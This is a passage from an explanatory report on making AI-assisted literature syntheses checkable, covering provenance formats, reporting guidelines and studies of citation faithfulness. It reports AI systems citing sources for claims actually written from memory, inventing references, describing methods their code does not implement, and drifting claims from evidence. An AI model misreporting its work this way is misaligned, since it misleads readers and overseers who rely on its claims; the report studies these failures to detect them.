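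Screening benchmarks have a different problem, because the completed review they use as the standard may be wrong. Pieper's team and the original reviewers included 21 different articles between them and agreed on 13, or 62%. An AI system that matched the original review to the same degree would do as well as a second human team, but a benchmark would count eight errors. In the irritable bowel reviews, a system that found the 22 missing trials would lose points for each of them. For a fair test, someone needs to examine the disagreements, decide who was right, and publish the decisions.

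### If the record is complete, can the synthesis be reproduced?

Many people hope that a full log will solve the problem, on the grounds that a complete record makes a synthesis reproducible. That argument needs four premises:

1. The record contains everything that affected the result.
2. Everything in the record is still available.
3. The same components, given the same inputs, produce the same output.
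4. A matching output is what a reader needs.

Rethlefsen and colleagues' data provide a rough test of whether complete reporting makes a search reproducible. Of their 453 searches, 22 reported all six details the team considered essential, and 16 of those 22 came within 10% of the original number of records when rerun. Only 31 of the other 431 did, partly because many of them gave no original number to compare against. Complete reporting clearly helps, but 6 of the 22 fully reported searches still did not reproduce.

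Software should be able to keep a complete record more easily than people can, since a program can save every query, passage and prompt as it runs. But users of a hosted model can record only what the provider reveals. If the provider changes the model without changing its name, the log will be accurate but won't show the change.

Availability is harder to guarantee. One of the reviews that Rethlefsen and colleagues examined used a search platform that has since shut down. Hamilton and colleagues could not rerun one search because the public has no access to the register. CINAHL, an index of nursing research, is still available, but it exists in several versions on the same platform, and a search gives slightly different results in each. When a company withdraws a hosted model, nobody outside the company can rerun any synthesis that used it, however good the log. A team can avoid this by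 using a model with open weights and keeping a copy, along with copies of every document that the agent read, though it may have no right to share documents from behind a paywall.

Hosted models don't reliably produce the same output twice because of random sampling and the way they run across machines. A team that runs an open model on its own computer, with fixed software and a fixed random seed, can get much closer to identical output, but this restricts the choice of model, and the best systems of late 2026 are mostly hosted.

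If a synthesis program saves every response from the model, it can replay them and produce an identical report every time, without the model reading anything. The match would show that nobody had altered the log, but not that the report was correct. If the agent took a number from the wrong row of a table, the replay would give the same wrong number.

The argument therefore holds only for a system whose owners have frozen the model, the software and the documents. Even then, getting the same text again doesn't establish that the text is right.

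### Rerun it or check it?

Alternatively, the result can be made checkable without rerunning the synthesis. For the Drug D figure, that would mean publishing the list of twelve trials, the deaths in each group, the reasons for excluding other trials and the formula. A reader with a spreadsheet could then recalculate 0.85 in ten years, even if the model had changed or was no longer available.

Evidence from reviews done by people favours this approach. Nguyen and colleagues could fully reproduce 82 of the 121 meta-analyses without help from the original authors, because the reviews contained the necessary numbers. They didn't need to repeat the searches, the step that gave Rethlefsen and colleagues the most trouble. Checking also finds errors that an identical rerun would repeat, such as a number taken from the wrong row.

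Someone checking a synthesis's citations sees only the version the author chose to publish. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance in any run of missing the two trials that found no benefit. An author who runs it ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one report without them, and could publish it. Every citation in that report would pass inspection. A second person who ran the agent a few times would see that most runs find the missing trials. Rerunning the agent is therefore a better test of what a synthesis leaves out than checking its citations, and it costs far less than having a team of reviewers repeat the work.

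Fu and Schneider propose that authors submit a machine-readable reference list and a graph linking each of their assertions to the text snippets that support or oppose it. A journal editor or peer reviewer could then regenerate the snippets and check whether the argument still held. In their example, an author asserts that researchers disagree about whether banning users reduces antisocial behaviour online. The new snippets could be worded differently as long as some still reported that bans work and others that they don't. If they all reported no evidence that bans work, the assertion would lose its support and the section would count as irreproducible.

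This standard is sensible because it ignores differences that don't matter to the reader, but it is untested. Fu and Schneider propose it in a position paper, describe their own answer as probably insufficient, and acknowledge that a model could introduce the same misquotation in both versions.

A result that others can check seems the better minimum, since it doesn't depend on a company keeping a model online. When a decision depends on the synthesis, reruns are worth adding to measure how much the answer varies, though the text shouldn't be expected to match. Reruns are also more useful when the synthesis can be checked. If a rerun finds fourteen trials and a risk ratio of 0.88, a reader who has both lists of trials can see which two are new and decide whether they belong. Without the lists, the reader has no way to choose between the two risk ratios.

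## Standards for recording where a claim came from

A reader can check the Drug D figure without rerunning the synthesis only if somebody has recorded the trials, the numbers and the reasons for each choice in a form others can follow. Data formats can let software trace a claim back through its sources. Reporting rules list what a review must disclose.

### The Drug D sentence in PROV

W3C PROV is a format for provenance, which is information about where something came from and how it was produced. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops technical standards for the web, published it in 2013. Gil and Miles (2013), in *PROV Model Primer*, describe its three basic types:

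- An entity is a thing of any kind, such as a paper, a dataset or a sentence.
- An activity is something that happens and that uses or produces entities, such as reading a paper.
- An agent is a person, organisation or piece of software that bears some responsibility for an activity.

Named relations connect entities, activities and agents. The relation `used` links an activity to an entity it used, and `wasGeneratedBy` links an entity to the activity that produced it. `wasAssociatedWith` links an activity to an agent, and `actedOnBehalfOf` links that agent to the one it acted for. `wasDerivedFrom` means that one entity exists, or has the content it has, at least partly because of another.

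The table below encodes the last part of the Drug D path for a simple system in which one model reads and another writes. It uses slightly simplified Turtle, one of several notations for PROV. The letter "a" stands for "is a", and a semicolon means that the next statement has the same subject.

| Line | Record | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `metaAnalysis a Entity` | The meta-analysis is one of the things in the record |
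| 2 | `snippet a Entity ; wasQuotedFrom metaAnalysis` | The search engine's snippet copies words from it |
| 3 | `reading a Activity ; used snippet ; wasAssociatedWith readerModel` | A model read the snippet |
| 4 | `note a Entity ; value "15% lower mortality" ; wasGeneratedBy reading` | The reading produced a note |
| 5 | `writing a Activity ; used note ; wasAssociatedWith writerModel` | A second model wrote from the note |
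| 6 | `writerModel a Agent ; actedOnBehalfOf reviewTeam` | The second model worked for the review team |
| 7 | `sentence a Entity ; value "Drug D lowers 90-day mortality by 15%" ; wasGeneratedBy writing` | The writing produced the sentence |
| 8 | `sentence generatedAtTime "2026-11-03T10:15:00"` | This happened at 10:15 on 3 November 2026 |
| 9 | `sentence wasDerivedFrom metaAnalysis` | The sentence owes its content at least partly to the meta-analysis |

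Line 3 lists only the snippet, so the reading model apparently never opened the paper. The note in line 4 already lacks the word "relative", so the word was lost before the writing model used the note. A reader can see this only because the record includes the note's text, which PROV allows but does not require.

The record doesn't show whether the meta-analysis supports the sentence. If the second model had written "Drug D raises 90-day mortality by 15%", only the text in line 7 would change. Line 9 would still be true, because even a misreading of a paper is partly based on that paper. Line 1 would be the same if a model had invented the meta-analysis. Rasheed and colleagues criticise this limitation.

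PROV is better at handling versions. Gil and Miles describe a reader who quotes a fact from an online article, whose author later changes the article. The author still sees one article, but the reader now has two versions. PROV can give each version its own entry and link both to an entry for the article in general. A record could likewise show whether a model read the preprint of the Drug D meta-analysis or the published article.

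In the primer's main example, a blogger called Betty suspects an error in a newspaper's chart of crime statistics. She learns from the record that Derek, who works for a chart company, compiled the chart from a government dataset. The records come from different organisations but can be combined because they use the same model. The code for the example, which the Physiome Project hosts, also includes a corrected dataset and a new chart derived from it.

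Corrections to the Drug D evidence could travel the same way. If the meta-analysts removed a retracted trial and published a new dataset, software could follow the links forward and find every sentence derived from the old dataset. This would work only if every organisation along the path had published its part of the record.

### Nanopublications, micropublications, typed citations and packages

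Several other formats add what PROV lacks. A nanopublication is a single claim that someone publishes on its own, with its own identifier, in a form that software can read. It has three parts, which for Drug D might contain the following:

- **Assertion:** in adults in intensive care, Drug D has a risk ratio of 0.85 for death within 90 days.
- **Provenance:** the figure comes from a meta-analysis that pooled twelve trials.
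- **Publication information:** who created this nanopublication, when, and under what licence.

Keeping the second and third parts separate is useful when an AI system extracts the claim, because the meta-analysts are responsible for the 0.85 and whoever runs the system is responsible for copying it correctly. Because the assertion is a formal statement, software can also collect every nanopublication about Drug D and compare them. But a formal statement contains only what its creator encodes. The assertion above omits the confidence interval, and a hedge such as "may reduce" is harder to encode than a number.

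A micropublication records the argument for a claim by linking the claim to the statements, data and methods that support it. It can also link to work that challenges the claim. For Drug D, it could link the sentence to the pooled ratio, the ratio to the twelve trials, and the argument to a later paper that disputes one of the trials. Of these formats, micropublications come closest to the idea of support used here, although their links record only what somebody believed the evidence established.

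The Citation Typing Ontology (CiTO) is a vocabulary of reasons for citing a work, such as "cites as evidence", "confirms", "disputes" and "uses method in". Greenberg had to classify the citations about beta amyloid by hand to find the bias against critical papers. With typed citations, software could have done much of the counting. But authors choose the types, so the citations in the three papers that cited a contrary result as confirming the belief would presumably have been labelled "confirms".

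RO-Crate is a way to package files with a machine-readable list of what each file is and how the files relate. Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026) use it in *Inspectable AI for Science* to record AI help with writing. In their demonstration, a small open model drafts a related-work section from notes that people wrote after reading the papers. The package contains the notes, prompts, model settings, drafts and a log, along with a one-page card that describes how the model was used and who checked its output.

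For Drug D, such a package could hold the snippet, the note and a spreadsheet of deaths per group, so a reader would not depend on web pages staying online. Copyright might prevent it from including the trial articles. Binkyte and colleagues present their system as a proposal and have not yet tested whether reviewers find the packages useful.

None of these formats has become a routine part of scientific publishing. An ordinary journal article still supports a sentence with only a reference, and a deep research agent usually gives only a link. Nanopublications have spread mostly in the life sciences, where software can export them in bulk from existing databases.

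Uptake has probably been limited because authors do the work while others benefit. Searching across machine-readable claims is also not very useful until many papers contain them. Binkyte and colleagues add several obstacles specific to AI. Researchers who disclose AI help risk being thought less competent, which gives them a reason to say little. Logs may contain confidential material. Researchers' use of AI is scattered across tools and exploratory conversations, whereas Binkyte and colleagues' package assumes one structured session. Editors would also have to inspect all the material documenting AI use.

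An AI system that logs its own work could remove some of the effort of recording where claims came from. Its logs would be longer than most readers want, though, so someone would still have to build tools to search them.

### Existing, complete and unaltered records

Formats such as PROV and RO-Crate mainly help teams produce records in a form others can use. A team can still publish a record that omits important steps, or change a complete record later.

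Completeness is much harder to ensure. Suppose the agent in the Drug D example also read a second meta-analysis with a risk ratio of 0.97 and ignored it. The record could omit that step, and all nine lines would still be true. To notice the omission, a reader needs something outside the record to compare it with. A protocol registered in advance could state how many times the team would run the agent, and the model provider's usage log could show how many times they did. Counts can also reveal missing records, though not a search that nobody logged. If a review reports 4,000 records found, 3,900 excluded and 80 included, then 20 are unaccounted for.

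Hashes and signatures help show that nobody has altered the record. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and even a one-letter change gives a different code. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code. Binkyte and colleagues print one on their card for the files that went into the model. Nanopublications often have a hash built into their identifiers, so anyone who follows the identifier can check whether the content has changed.

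A hash stored beside the file offers little protection, because someone who edits the file can calculate a new hash and replace the old one. The team has to deposit the hash somewhere the team can't alter it, such as a journal or a public archive that dates it. A digital signature adds evidence of who issued the record. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. This prevents outsiders from passing off an altered log as the original, but the signers can still edit their own log and sign it again, so a signed log also needs a dated copy outside their control.

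Hashes do little to show that a record is complete. A system can include each log entry's hash in the next entry, so that deleting an entry from the middle breaks the chain. But an author could still run an agent ten times, publish the most convenient run, and give it a valid signature. Readers also can't recover a text from its hash. Binkyte and colleagues replaced transcripts and timestamps with hashes to keep their submission anonymous, so a reader could check a transcript against its hash only if the team later released it.

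### What PRISMA 2020 requires

Unlike data formats, reporting rules specify what authors should describe in ordinary prose and tables. The main one for systematic reviews is PRISMA 2020 (Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic reviews and Meta-Analyses), which has 27 items.

For the Drug D meta-analysis, PRISMA would cover the search for trials and the pooling of their results. The meta-analysts would have to give the full search strategy for every database and the date of each search, and say how many people screened the records and whether they worked independently. A flow diagram would show how many records they found, excluded and kept. They would also have to list the characteristics and results of each trial, describe any changes to their protocol, and say which data and code are public. A reader could then trace the 0.85 back to the deaths in each trial.

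Under PRISMA, reviewers should also report their use of automation tools, for instance in selecting studies and collecting data, and the flow diagram has a place for records those tools removed. But PRISMA predates the widespread use of language models. A team could report using one to screen abstracts without giving the prompt, the model's version, its error rate on a test sample or the share of its decisions that a person checked. Moghaddam and Alipour add that PRISMA and related guidelines don't specify when using AI is justified, which of its outputs need testing first, or which decisions a person must approve.

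### Rules for reviews that use AI

The Responsible use of AI in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE) guidance is the most widely backed attempt to fill the gap. According to a presentation on the US National Academies website, its developers began with an online survey that drew 164 responses, and more than 30 authors from evidence organisations around the world joined them. A third version appeared on 13 March 2026, according to the UBC Wiki.

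*Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel‐Storr and colleagues, 2025) sets out a common position adopted by four organisations that publish systematic reviews: Cochrane and JBI, which cover health care; the Campbell Collaboration, which covers social policy; and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence. It makes review authors accountable for everything in their reviews. They must declare any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as whether a study is eligible, what its numbers are or how strong the evidence is. They generally don't have to declare AI help with spelling, grammar or structure.

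The declaration should include:

- the name and version of each tool and the date of use
- what it did and at which stage
- why using it was justified, with evidence of its accuracy
- any financial or other interest in the tool
- its limitations and how they might have affected the review

Authors should also publish prompts, outputs and code "wherever possible and practical", which gives them a lot of discretion. Under these rules, a reader would learn that a model had extracted the Drug D death counts and how accurate it usually was, but not which counts it had extracted correctly.

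Holst, Moenck and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Reporting of AI in Systematic Literature Reviews*, propose a more detailed checklist called PRISMA-trAIce. Reviewers who follow it report the full prompts or a detailed description of them, the model's settings, the share of its outputs that people checked, and how those people resolved disagreements. Its flow diagram gives separate counts of records excluded by AI and by people. For Drug D, a reader could then see whether a person had looked at the abstracts of the rejected trials.

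The researchers adapted the items from existing guidelines for AI research, without a formal expert consensus process or user testing. They argue that a guideline that takes several years to develop could be obsolete when it is published. For example, the developers of an earlier project, PRISMA-AI, announced it in 2022 but had not published it when Holst and colleagues wrote. It is also mainly for reviews that study AI, not reviews that use it.

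The group that oversees PRISMA rejected the new checklist in August 2026. In *PRISMA-trAIce*, Moher, Page and colleagues (2026) object that Holst's team did not follow the process for approving extensions and gave very little information on how it chose the items. They also worry that the name will confuse authors about which checklist to use. They agree that PRISMA needs guidance on AI and are leading work on an official version, which they expect soon.

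The objection to the name seems fair, since readers will take "PRISMA" to mean that experts have agreed on the items, but it doesn't show that the items are bad. A review team that needs a checklist now could use this one alongside PRISMA 2020, as long as the team doesn't present it as an official extension.

### ARISMA's layers and human checkpoints

ARISMA, the guideline by Moghaddam and Alipour, goes beyond disclosure. It sets conditions that AI must meet before it can influence a review and calls for a log at each stage showing whether it met them. The matching human checkpoints would guard against specific errors in the Drug D example.

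| Layer | What the log shows | What a person must do | Error this might prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Which records the software merged or removed | Decide ambiguous cases and group reports of the same study | Counting one trial twice |
| Screening | What the model recommended and where people overrode it | Approve every final exclusion after reading the full text | Losing a trial that found no benefit |
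| Extraction | Which fields the AI filled in and which a person confirmed | Check every number used in the analysis against its source | Taking the 28-day figure for the 90-day one |
| Synthesis | Whether the prose came from verified tables | Check every claim that affects the conclusions | Writing "15%" without "relative" |

The amount of checking depends on the consequences of an error. A country name or study design needs only a quick check, while a theme suggested by the AI needs a human coder's agreement. A number that affects the pooled result needs confirmation line by line or page by page.

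Screening works on a similar scale. The model first judges a sample that people have already labelled, including known relevant studies and borderline ones. Depending on how many relevant records it finds, the team may let it rank records for people to read or recommend exclusions that people check. In a review meant to support treatment guidelines, it may normally only act as a second reviewer or help set priorities.

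To keep this permission, the team has to repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt, the eligibility criteria or the mix of papers changes substantially, or people start overriding the model more often. It must date and justify each change and keep a list of important errors, such as a missed study or an invented number. These rules would help with the unannounced changes to hosted models, but only if someone notices the change or the results get worse.

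Moghaddam and Alipour prefer that AI-assisted reviews keep records others can audit, much like the Drug D spreadsheet, and don't expect anyone to reproduce a review word for word. In their checklist, they ask authors to share prompts, model details, test scripts and audit logs where the law and ethics allow. But the checklist, like Flemyng's declaration and the PRISMA-trAIce checklist, doesn't call for hashes or signatures, so readers have to trust that nobody edited the logs before publication.

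The evidence for ARISMA is thin. Twenty-one researchers and information specialists reviewed the draft in video calls of 45 to 60 minutes. They discussed which stages the guideline should cover, how to distinguish kinds of AI use, and whether the checkpoints, checklists and diagrams were clear. Moghaddam and Alipour chose the reviewers for their expertise, not as a representative sample, and used their comments to revise the guideline.

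That process can find gaps and confusing instructions, but it can't show whether review teams would follow the guideline, how much time it would take, or whether the finished reviews would contain fewer errors. Answering those questions would require teams to carry out reviews with and without the guideline. Moghaddam and Alipour acknowledge that the consultation didn't test effectiveness and call for broader evaluation.

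### Paperwork filled in afterwards

Sceptics might object that rules like these produce paperwork, since an author can finish the review and then, on the day of submission, find a sentence to match each checklist item. But some items can't be completed honestly that late, because an author can't recover a prompt they didn't save or remember why they excluded the 300th abstract.

Experience with PRISMA supports much of this objection. *Adherence to PRISMA 2020 statement assessed through the expanded checklist* (Ivaldi, Burgos and colleagues, 2024) examined 222 reviews of interventions published since January 2022. Only 67 (30%) used PRISMA 2020, and none followed it completely. *Reporting quality of systematic reviews published from 2011 to 2024* examined 20 reviews from one nursing journal and found that they met 64.7% of the items on average. Two gave registration details, and none reported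 whether the protocol had changed.

Using the checklist may not make much difference either. *Enhancing Reporting Quality Using the Preferred Reporting Items for Systematic Review* compared emergency medicine reviews that used PRISMA 2020 with reviews that didn't. Those that used it were significantly better on only one of 41 items, assessing bias from missing results. No review in either group met every item. The reviews did 99.6% of what the checklist asks for in the introduction but only 62.3% of what it asks for in the methods, which matter most for tracing a claim. The comparison was not an experiment and could have missed a small benefit on other items.

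Many authors also misunderstand what the checklist is for. *PRISMA 2020 Is a Reporting Guideline for Systematic Reviews* examined how 200 reviews described their use of it. Only 20.5% made clear that they used it to guide reporting. Another 55.5% described it inadequately, typically as a guide to conducting the review, and the rest were unclear. Readers may therefore take "we followed PRISMA" as a sign of sound methods, which PRISMA does not assess.

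Disclosure of AI use seems to be no better. Moghaddam and Alipour cite an analysis in which only about 5% of reviews explicitly reported using machine learning. Some of the other 95% may not have used any, so the figure doesn't show how many used it without reporting it. *Bibliometric, methodological and reporting characteristics of systematic reviews* looked at 188 reviews that included a dedicated statement on AI use. In 92% of them, authors had used AI tools to write the manuscript, and only 42% referred to a protocol registered in advance. The researchers judged that authors shared too little about their prompts and how people had checked the output. Reviews with a dedicated statement are probably more open than average, so the rest may well disclose even less.

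These results are a reason to have software create the record during the work. *Paper Pilot* (Jha, Chaudhary and Kulkarni, 2026) describes a writing system that stops at eight points until the manuscript's owner approves something, such as the choice of literature, the evidence or a claim. Each point has conditions that block progress and requirements for an audit log. An author using such a system would have less of the record to reconstruct at the end.

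Automatic logging prevents missing entries more readily than careless ones. If an author clicks "approve" on forty numbers in a minute, the log will show forty human checks. Timestamps would at least make this visible, because nobody can compare forty numbers with their sources that quickly. A checklist that an author fills in afterwards would show only that a person had verified the data.

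## Linking each claim to its evidence while the synthesis is written

A system's log can show which source it attached to each sentence, but the sentence may not have come from that source. For example, a language model may have learned in training that Drug D lowers mortality. It can write that claim from memory, then cite a meta-analysis that the search returned. The citation will pass a check of whether the source supports the claim, but the log will wrongly suggest that the claim came from the meta-analysis.

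Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also influenced what the model wrote. They use the term post-rationalisation for cases where a model settles on an answer first and then looks for a document to cite.

### Did the source produce the sentence?

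The finished text looks the same whether the model used a document to write a claim or attached the citation afterwards, so researchers alter the documents and see what changes. Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, which Cohere had trained to answer from documents with citations. They took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor Penguin", added it to the end of another document and asked the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when it was a random one, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had previously cited it for something else.

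These percentages have no control, and the model might have cited some of the altered documents anyway. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control on Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller open model. When they used a document that the model had already cited for something else, and counted any citation of it, the model cited the unaltered document 100% of the time. A high rate in that version therefore means nothing by itself.

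The result for relevant but uncited documents held up. Planting four words in such a document moved the citation for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions, and for 2.9% on questions about web text. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, although the Ledger article was still among its documents.

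Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another reading, in which the planted words make the altered passage state part of the claim, so a model told to answer from its passages might reasonably cite it. The test shows only that the model chooses citations partly by matching words, not that the answer came from memory.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested that more directly. They picked a number, often a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the model again. In the Drug D example, they would change 0.85 to 0.93 in every passage and check whether the model still wrote "15%". A model that gives the false number is using the passages, and one that gives the original is using its memory.

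Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims came from memory, depending on the model. Within the Qwen family, the share rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, which had 14 billion parameters. The four larger models tested attached citations to 89% to 100% of their claims from memory, about as often as to their other claims.

Some of these answers may reflect good judgement. The 14-billion-parameter model relied on memory 8.5% of the time when the false date was two to five years off, and 17.6% of the time when it was more than a century off. In about a quarter of its cases, it gave both the source's number and the one it remembered, and said the source looked wrong. Abbas and colleagues did not count these responses as answers from memory.

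A standard entailment checker could not distinguish claims the model made from memory from its other claims. Abbas and colleagues explain that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so a support check finds no mismatch. That is true in ordinary use, but in their test they had edited the passages to contradict the claims made from memory, and a good checker should have noticed. The result therefore partly reflects a weak checker.

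van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama 3.1 8B, another small open model. They gave it the same question with a document that answered it and with one that didn't, then copied parts of its internal activity from one run into the other. For "What is the capital of Uganda?", the activity at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. The model seems to register that the document mentions the same name. Its representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences, which suggests that it may decide whether to cite in parallel with working out the answer.

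Training a model to search and answer correctly doesn't seem to make it cite more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B with rewards for correct answers. Two cited no more faithfully than the original model, and the third did slightly worse on one set of questions. The agents were given fixed passages, so the test doesn't show how they cite when they search for themselves. All four studies used short factual questions, and none tested a deep research agent writing a long report.

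### When the difference matters to a reader

Human authors often know a fact before they look for a reference, which is fine if the reference supports it. A reader who opens the meta-analysis and finds the 0.85 has the evidence, whether the system wrote the claim or found the source first.

The order matters more when the evidence has changed. If the meta-analysts remove a retracted trial and publish 0.93, a model that has memorized the earlier 0.85 may still write "15%" and cite the corrected paper. The swapped numbers in the experiment by Abbas and colleagues imitate this situation. Checking the sentence against the corrected paper would catch the error only if the checker compares the numbers properly.

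A system that looks for sources to support a conclusion it has already reached may never read the trials that disagree. A reader who counted ten such citations as ten reasons to believe the conclusion would overestimate the evidence.

Finally, a false path misleads anyone looking for the source of an error. If the record lists the meta-analysis as the origin of a wrong figure that came from the model's training data, an investigator will look for a misreading that never happened.

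### Four measures of an auditable report

Rasheed and colleagues propose a standard called Auditable Autonomous Research, which would have an agent build a graph of its evidence as it writes. The graph has three kinds of node:

- A source node holds an identifier, an excerpt and the time of retrieval.
- A reasoning node records an inference, whether it is a deduction, an induction or a synthesis, and the model that made it.
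- A claim node holds a statement and its place in the report.

Each link between nodes is labeled "supports", "contradicts", "refines" or "prerequisite", and each "supports" link also has a strength from 0 to 1. Software could then follow the links from any claim back to its sources. Rasheed and colleagues want checks to run during writing, so that the system can hold back unverified claims before anything builds on them.

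They propose four measures of the result:

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete path back to sources ÷ all claims |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim ÷ all citations |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report mentions ÷ all conflicts between its sources |
| Audit effort | Minutes that experts spend checking a sample of claims ÷ claims in the sample |

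A citation counts as sound if its support strength is above a threshold, which each field would set for itself.

Suppose an agent retrieves five sources on Drug D. Meta-analysis A reports a risk ratio of 0.85, and meta-analysis B concludes that the drug has no effect on deaths. Registry P shows that 20 in 100 intensive-care patients die without the drug, and registry Q puts the figure at 30. The fifth source is a survey of hospitals that use the drug. The agent writes five claims:

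| Claim | Source cited | Does that source alone support it? |
|---|---|---|
| In trials in intensive care, the risk of death within 90 days was about 15% lower, in relative terms, with Drug D | Meta-analysis A | Yes |
| Another meta-analysis found no effect on deaths | Meta-analysis B | Yes |
| Drug D prevents about three deaths per hundred patients in intensive care | Meta-analysis A | No |
| (the same claim) | Registry P | No |
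| Drug D shortens hospital stays | Hospital survey | No |
| Patients over 80 tolerate Drug D well | None | – |

Four of the five claims can be traced to a source, so provenance coverage is 4/5 = 0.8. Two of the five citations are sound, so provenance soundness is 2/5 = 0.4. The sources disagree about whether the drug works and about how many patients die without it. The report mentions only the first of these two conflicts, so contradiction transparency is 1/2 = 0.5.

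The soundness score is too low because the formula tests one source at a time, and the claim about three deaths per hundred needs both of its sources. If a checker judged the two sources together, soundness would be 4/5 = 0.8. Coverage is too high because it counts the claim about hospital stays as traceable, even though that claim traces to a source that doesn't support it. The conflict that the agent left out also matters, because with registry Q's figure the drug would prevent 4.5 deaths per hundred.

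Rasheed and colleagues give an example with a soundness of 0.25 but explain the number in two ways. In one place they say that one citation in four is valid, which matches the formula. In another they say that one claim in four has a complete path, but that would be coverage, and the example has only three claims. The conflicts in the example are also between a source and a claim, whereas the formula counts conflicts between sources. A developer would have to resolve these inconsistencies before using the measures.

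Measuring contradiction transparency also requires somebody to find every conflict among the sources, and the measure leaves out contrary papers that the agent never retrieved. To estimate audit effort automatically, Rasheed and colleagues suggest counting the steps and sources in a claim's path instead of timing experts. They do not report testing these measures on any system.

### Systems that keep evidence with their claims

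*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI research system of the same name from Google Cloud, which runs experiments and writes papers about them. Its developers set a standard they call chain-of-evidence. A claim about another paper must lead to a real work that matches the description, a number must lead to a recorded output, a description of a method must match the code, and a conclusion must follow from claims that meet these requirements.

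The system first drafts a summary in which every factual statement carries a tag pointing to a log line, a score or a reference. Ordinary software checks that each tag's target exists and that the scores match, and a language model looks for exaggeration. The system rewrites the summary until the checks find no problems or further rewriting stops helping. It then writes the paper and checks each claim again, but checks claims about other papers only against their abstracts. It removes the tags at the end, so a reader of the paper alone sees ordinary references.

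Meng and colleagues compared ScientistOne with four other systems. Each system used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write 15 papers on five computer-systems problems.

| System | Papers whose score came out again | Invented references | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
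| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The reference check tested only whether each cited work exists, not whether it supports the claim. ScientistOne also misdescribed one method despite its checks. The paper described a "hybrid neuro-symbolic solver" guided by a language model, but the code was a fixed routing rule that used no language model.

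In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) define claim drift as an unresolved mismatch between a claim that a system presents as supported and the sources, code or experiments behind it. In one case, their AI research system, XCIENTIST, was meant to add corrections to an existing traffic-forecasting model, but its code replaced the model. Reporting the result as an improvement from the added corrections would have been claim drift, but openly changing the plan and the claim together would not.

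Wang and colleagues calculate the claim drift rate by adding confirmed mismatches to claims that nobody could verify from the records, then dividing by the total number of claims. XCIENTIST's rate ranged from 3.6% to 16.7% across three research tasks and three kinds of link, compared with 10% to 100% for three other systems. Most of the difference came from missing records. Wang and colleagues later had GPT-6 Astra search more widely for evidence on the unverified claims. The table adds up their counts across tasks.

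| System | Links checked | Mismatches at first | Unverifiable at first | Mismatches after the wider search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XCIENTIST | 362 | 3 (1%) | 26 (7%) | 4 (1%) |
| EvoScientist | 111 | 1 (1%) | 56 (50%) | 9 (8%) |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 6 (5%) | 65 (59%) | 16 (14%) |
| AI-Scientist-v2 | 122 | 7 (6%) | 51 (42%) | 23 (19%) |

EvoScientist looked as accurate as XCIENTIST at first, but only because half of its links were unverifiable. For the three other systems together, the wider search found support for 113 of the 172 unverifiable links and a mismatch in 34. A missing record is therefore a warning sign, but a claim without one is more often right than wrong. The labels are also uncertain, because people who reviewed 20 selected records changed the labels on six, all to "supported".

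The developers of both systems ran these audits. Meng and colleagues had to adapt the competing systems to tasks they weren't designed for, and they warn that this distorted some of AI Scientist-v2's scores. Wang and colleagues compared different claims from each system, and their audit doesn't show which part of XCIENTIST accounts for the difference in results.

Both audits also cover experiments that AI systems ran themselves, where a number can be checked against a log file. In a literature synthesis, the evidence is mostly other people's prose. The closest equivalent in the XCIENTIST audit is the link between a design idea and the earlier research behind it. XCIENTIST did worst on these links in all three tasks, with rates of 8.3% to 16.7%. It would probably do worse in a literature review than its results on code and experiments suggest.

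### Claims that survive from draft to draft

A claim can also change as a system revises its text. *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory, 2026) proposes giving each claim its own identifier and record. The record would list the evidence, the exact value the system took from it, and the verdict of each check. Later drafts would inherit, revise or reject the claim, and nobody could delete earlier entries.

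If a journal retracted one of the twelve trials of Drug D, a checker would add a new verdict to the claim about mortality, and an editor could find every draft that contained the claim. Yin and colleagues have not tested the proposal. They suggest testing it by having people review papers with and without such records, and they accept that the records are useful only if they make reviewing easier.

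*ResearchLoop* (Xia and Wang, 2026) keeps the list of claims outside the agent. Each claim has a status, such as planned, admitted, blocked or contradicted. It can enter the paper as a result only after software has checked it against evidence requirements set by people or the protocol. An agent that kept the list itself could rewrite it to fit the story, or forget a blocked claim when its working memory filled up. Keeping the list outside prevents the agent from promoting its own claims without this check, but poor requirements will still let bad claims through.

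### The argument for auditing claim by claim

Rasheed and colleagues argue that research agents have to be auditable at the level of single claims. Their case needs roughly these premises:

1. People will rely on claims in AI-written research without repeating the work.
2. Some of the claims will be wrong or unsupported, and the text won't show which.
3. To check a claim, a person has to know what evidence it rests on.
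4. If the system doesn't record that evidence as it writes, finding it later costs about as much as doing the research.
5. With the record, checking costs much less.

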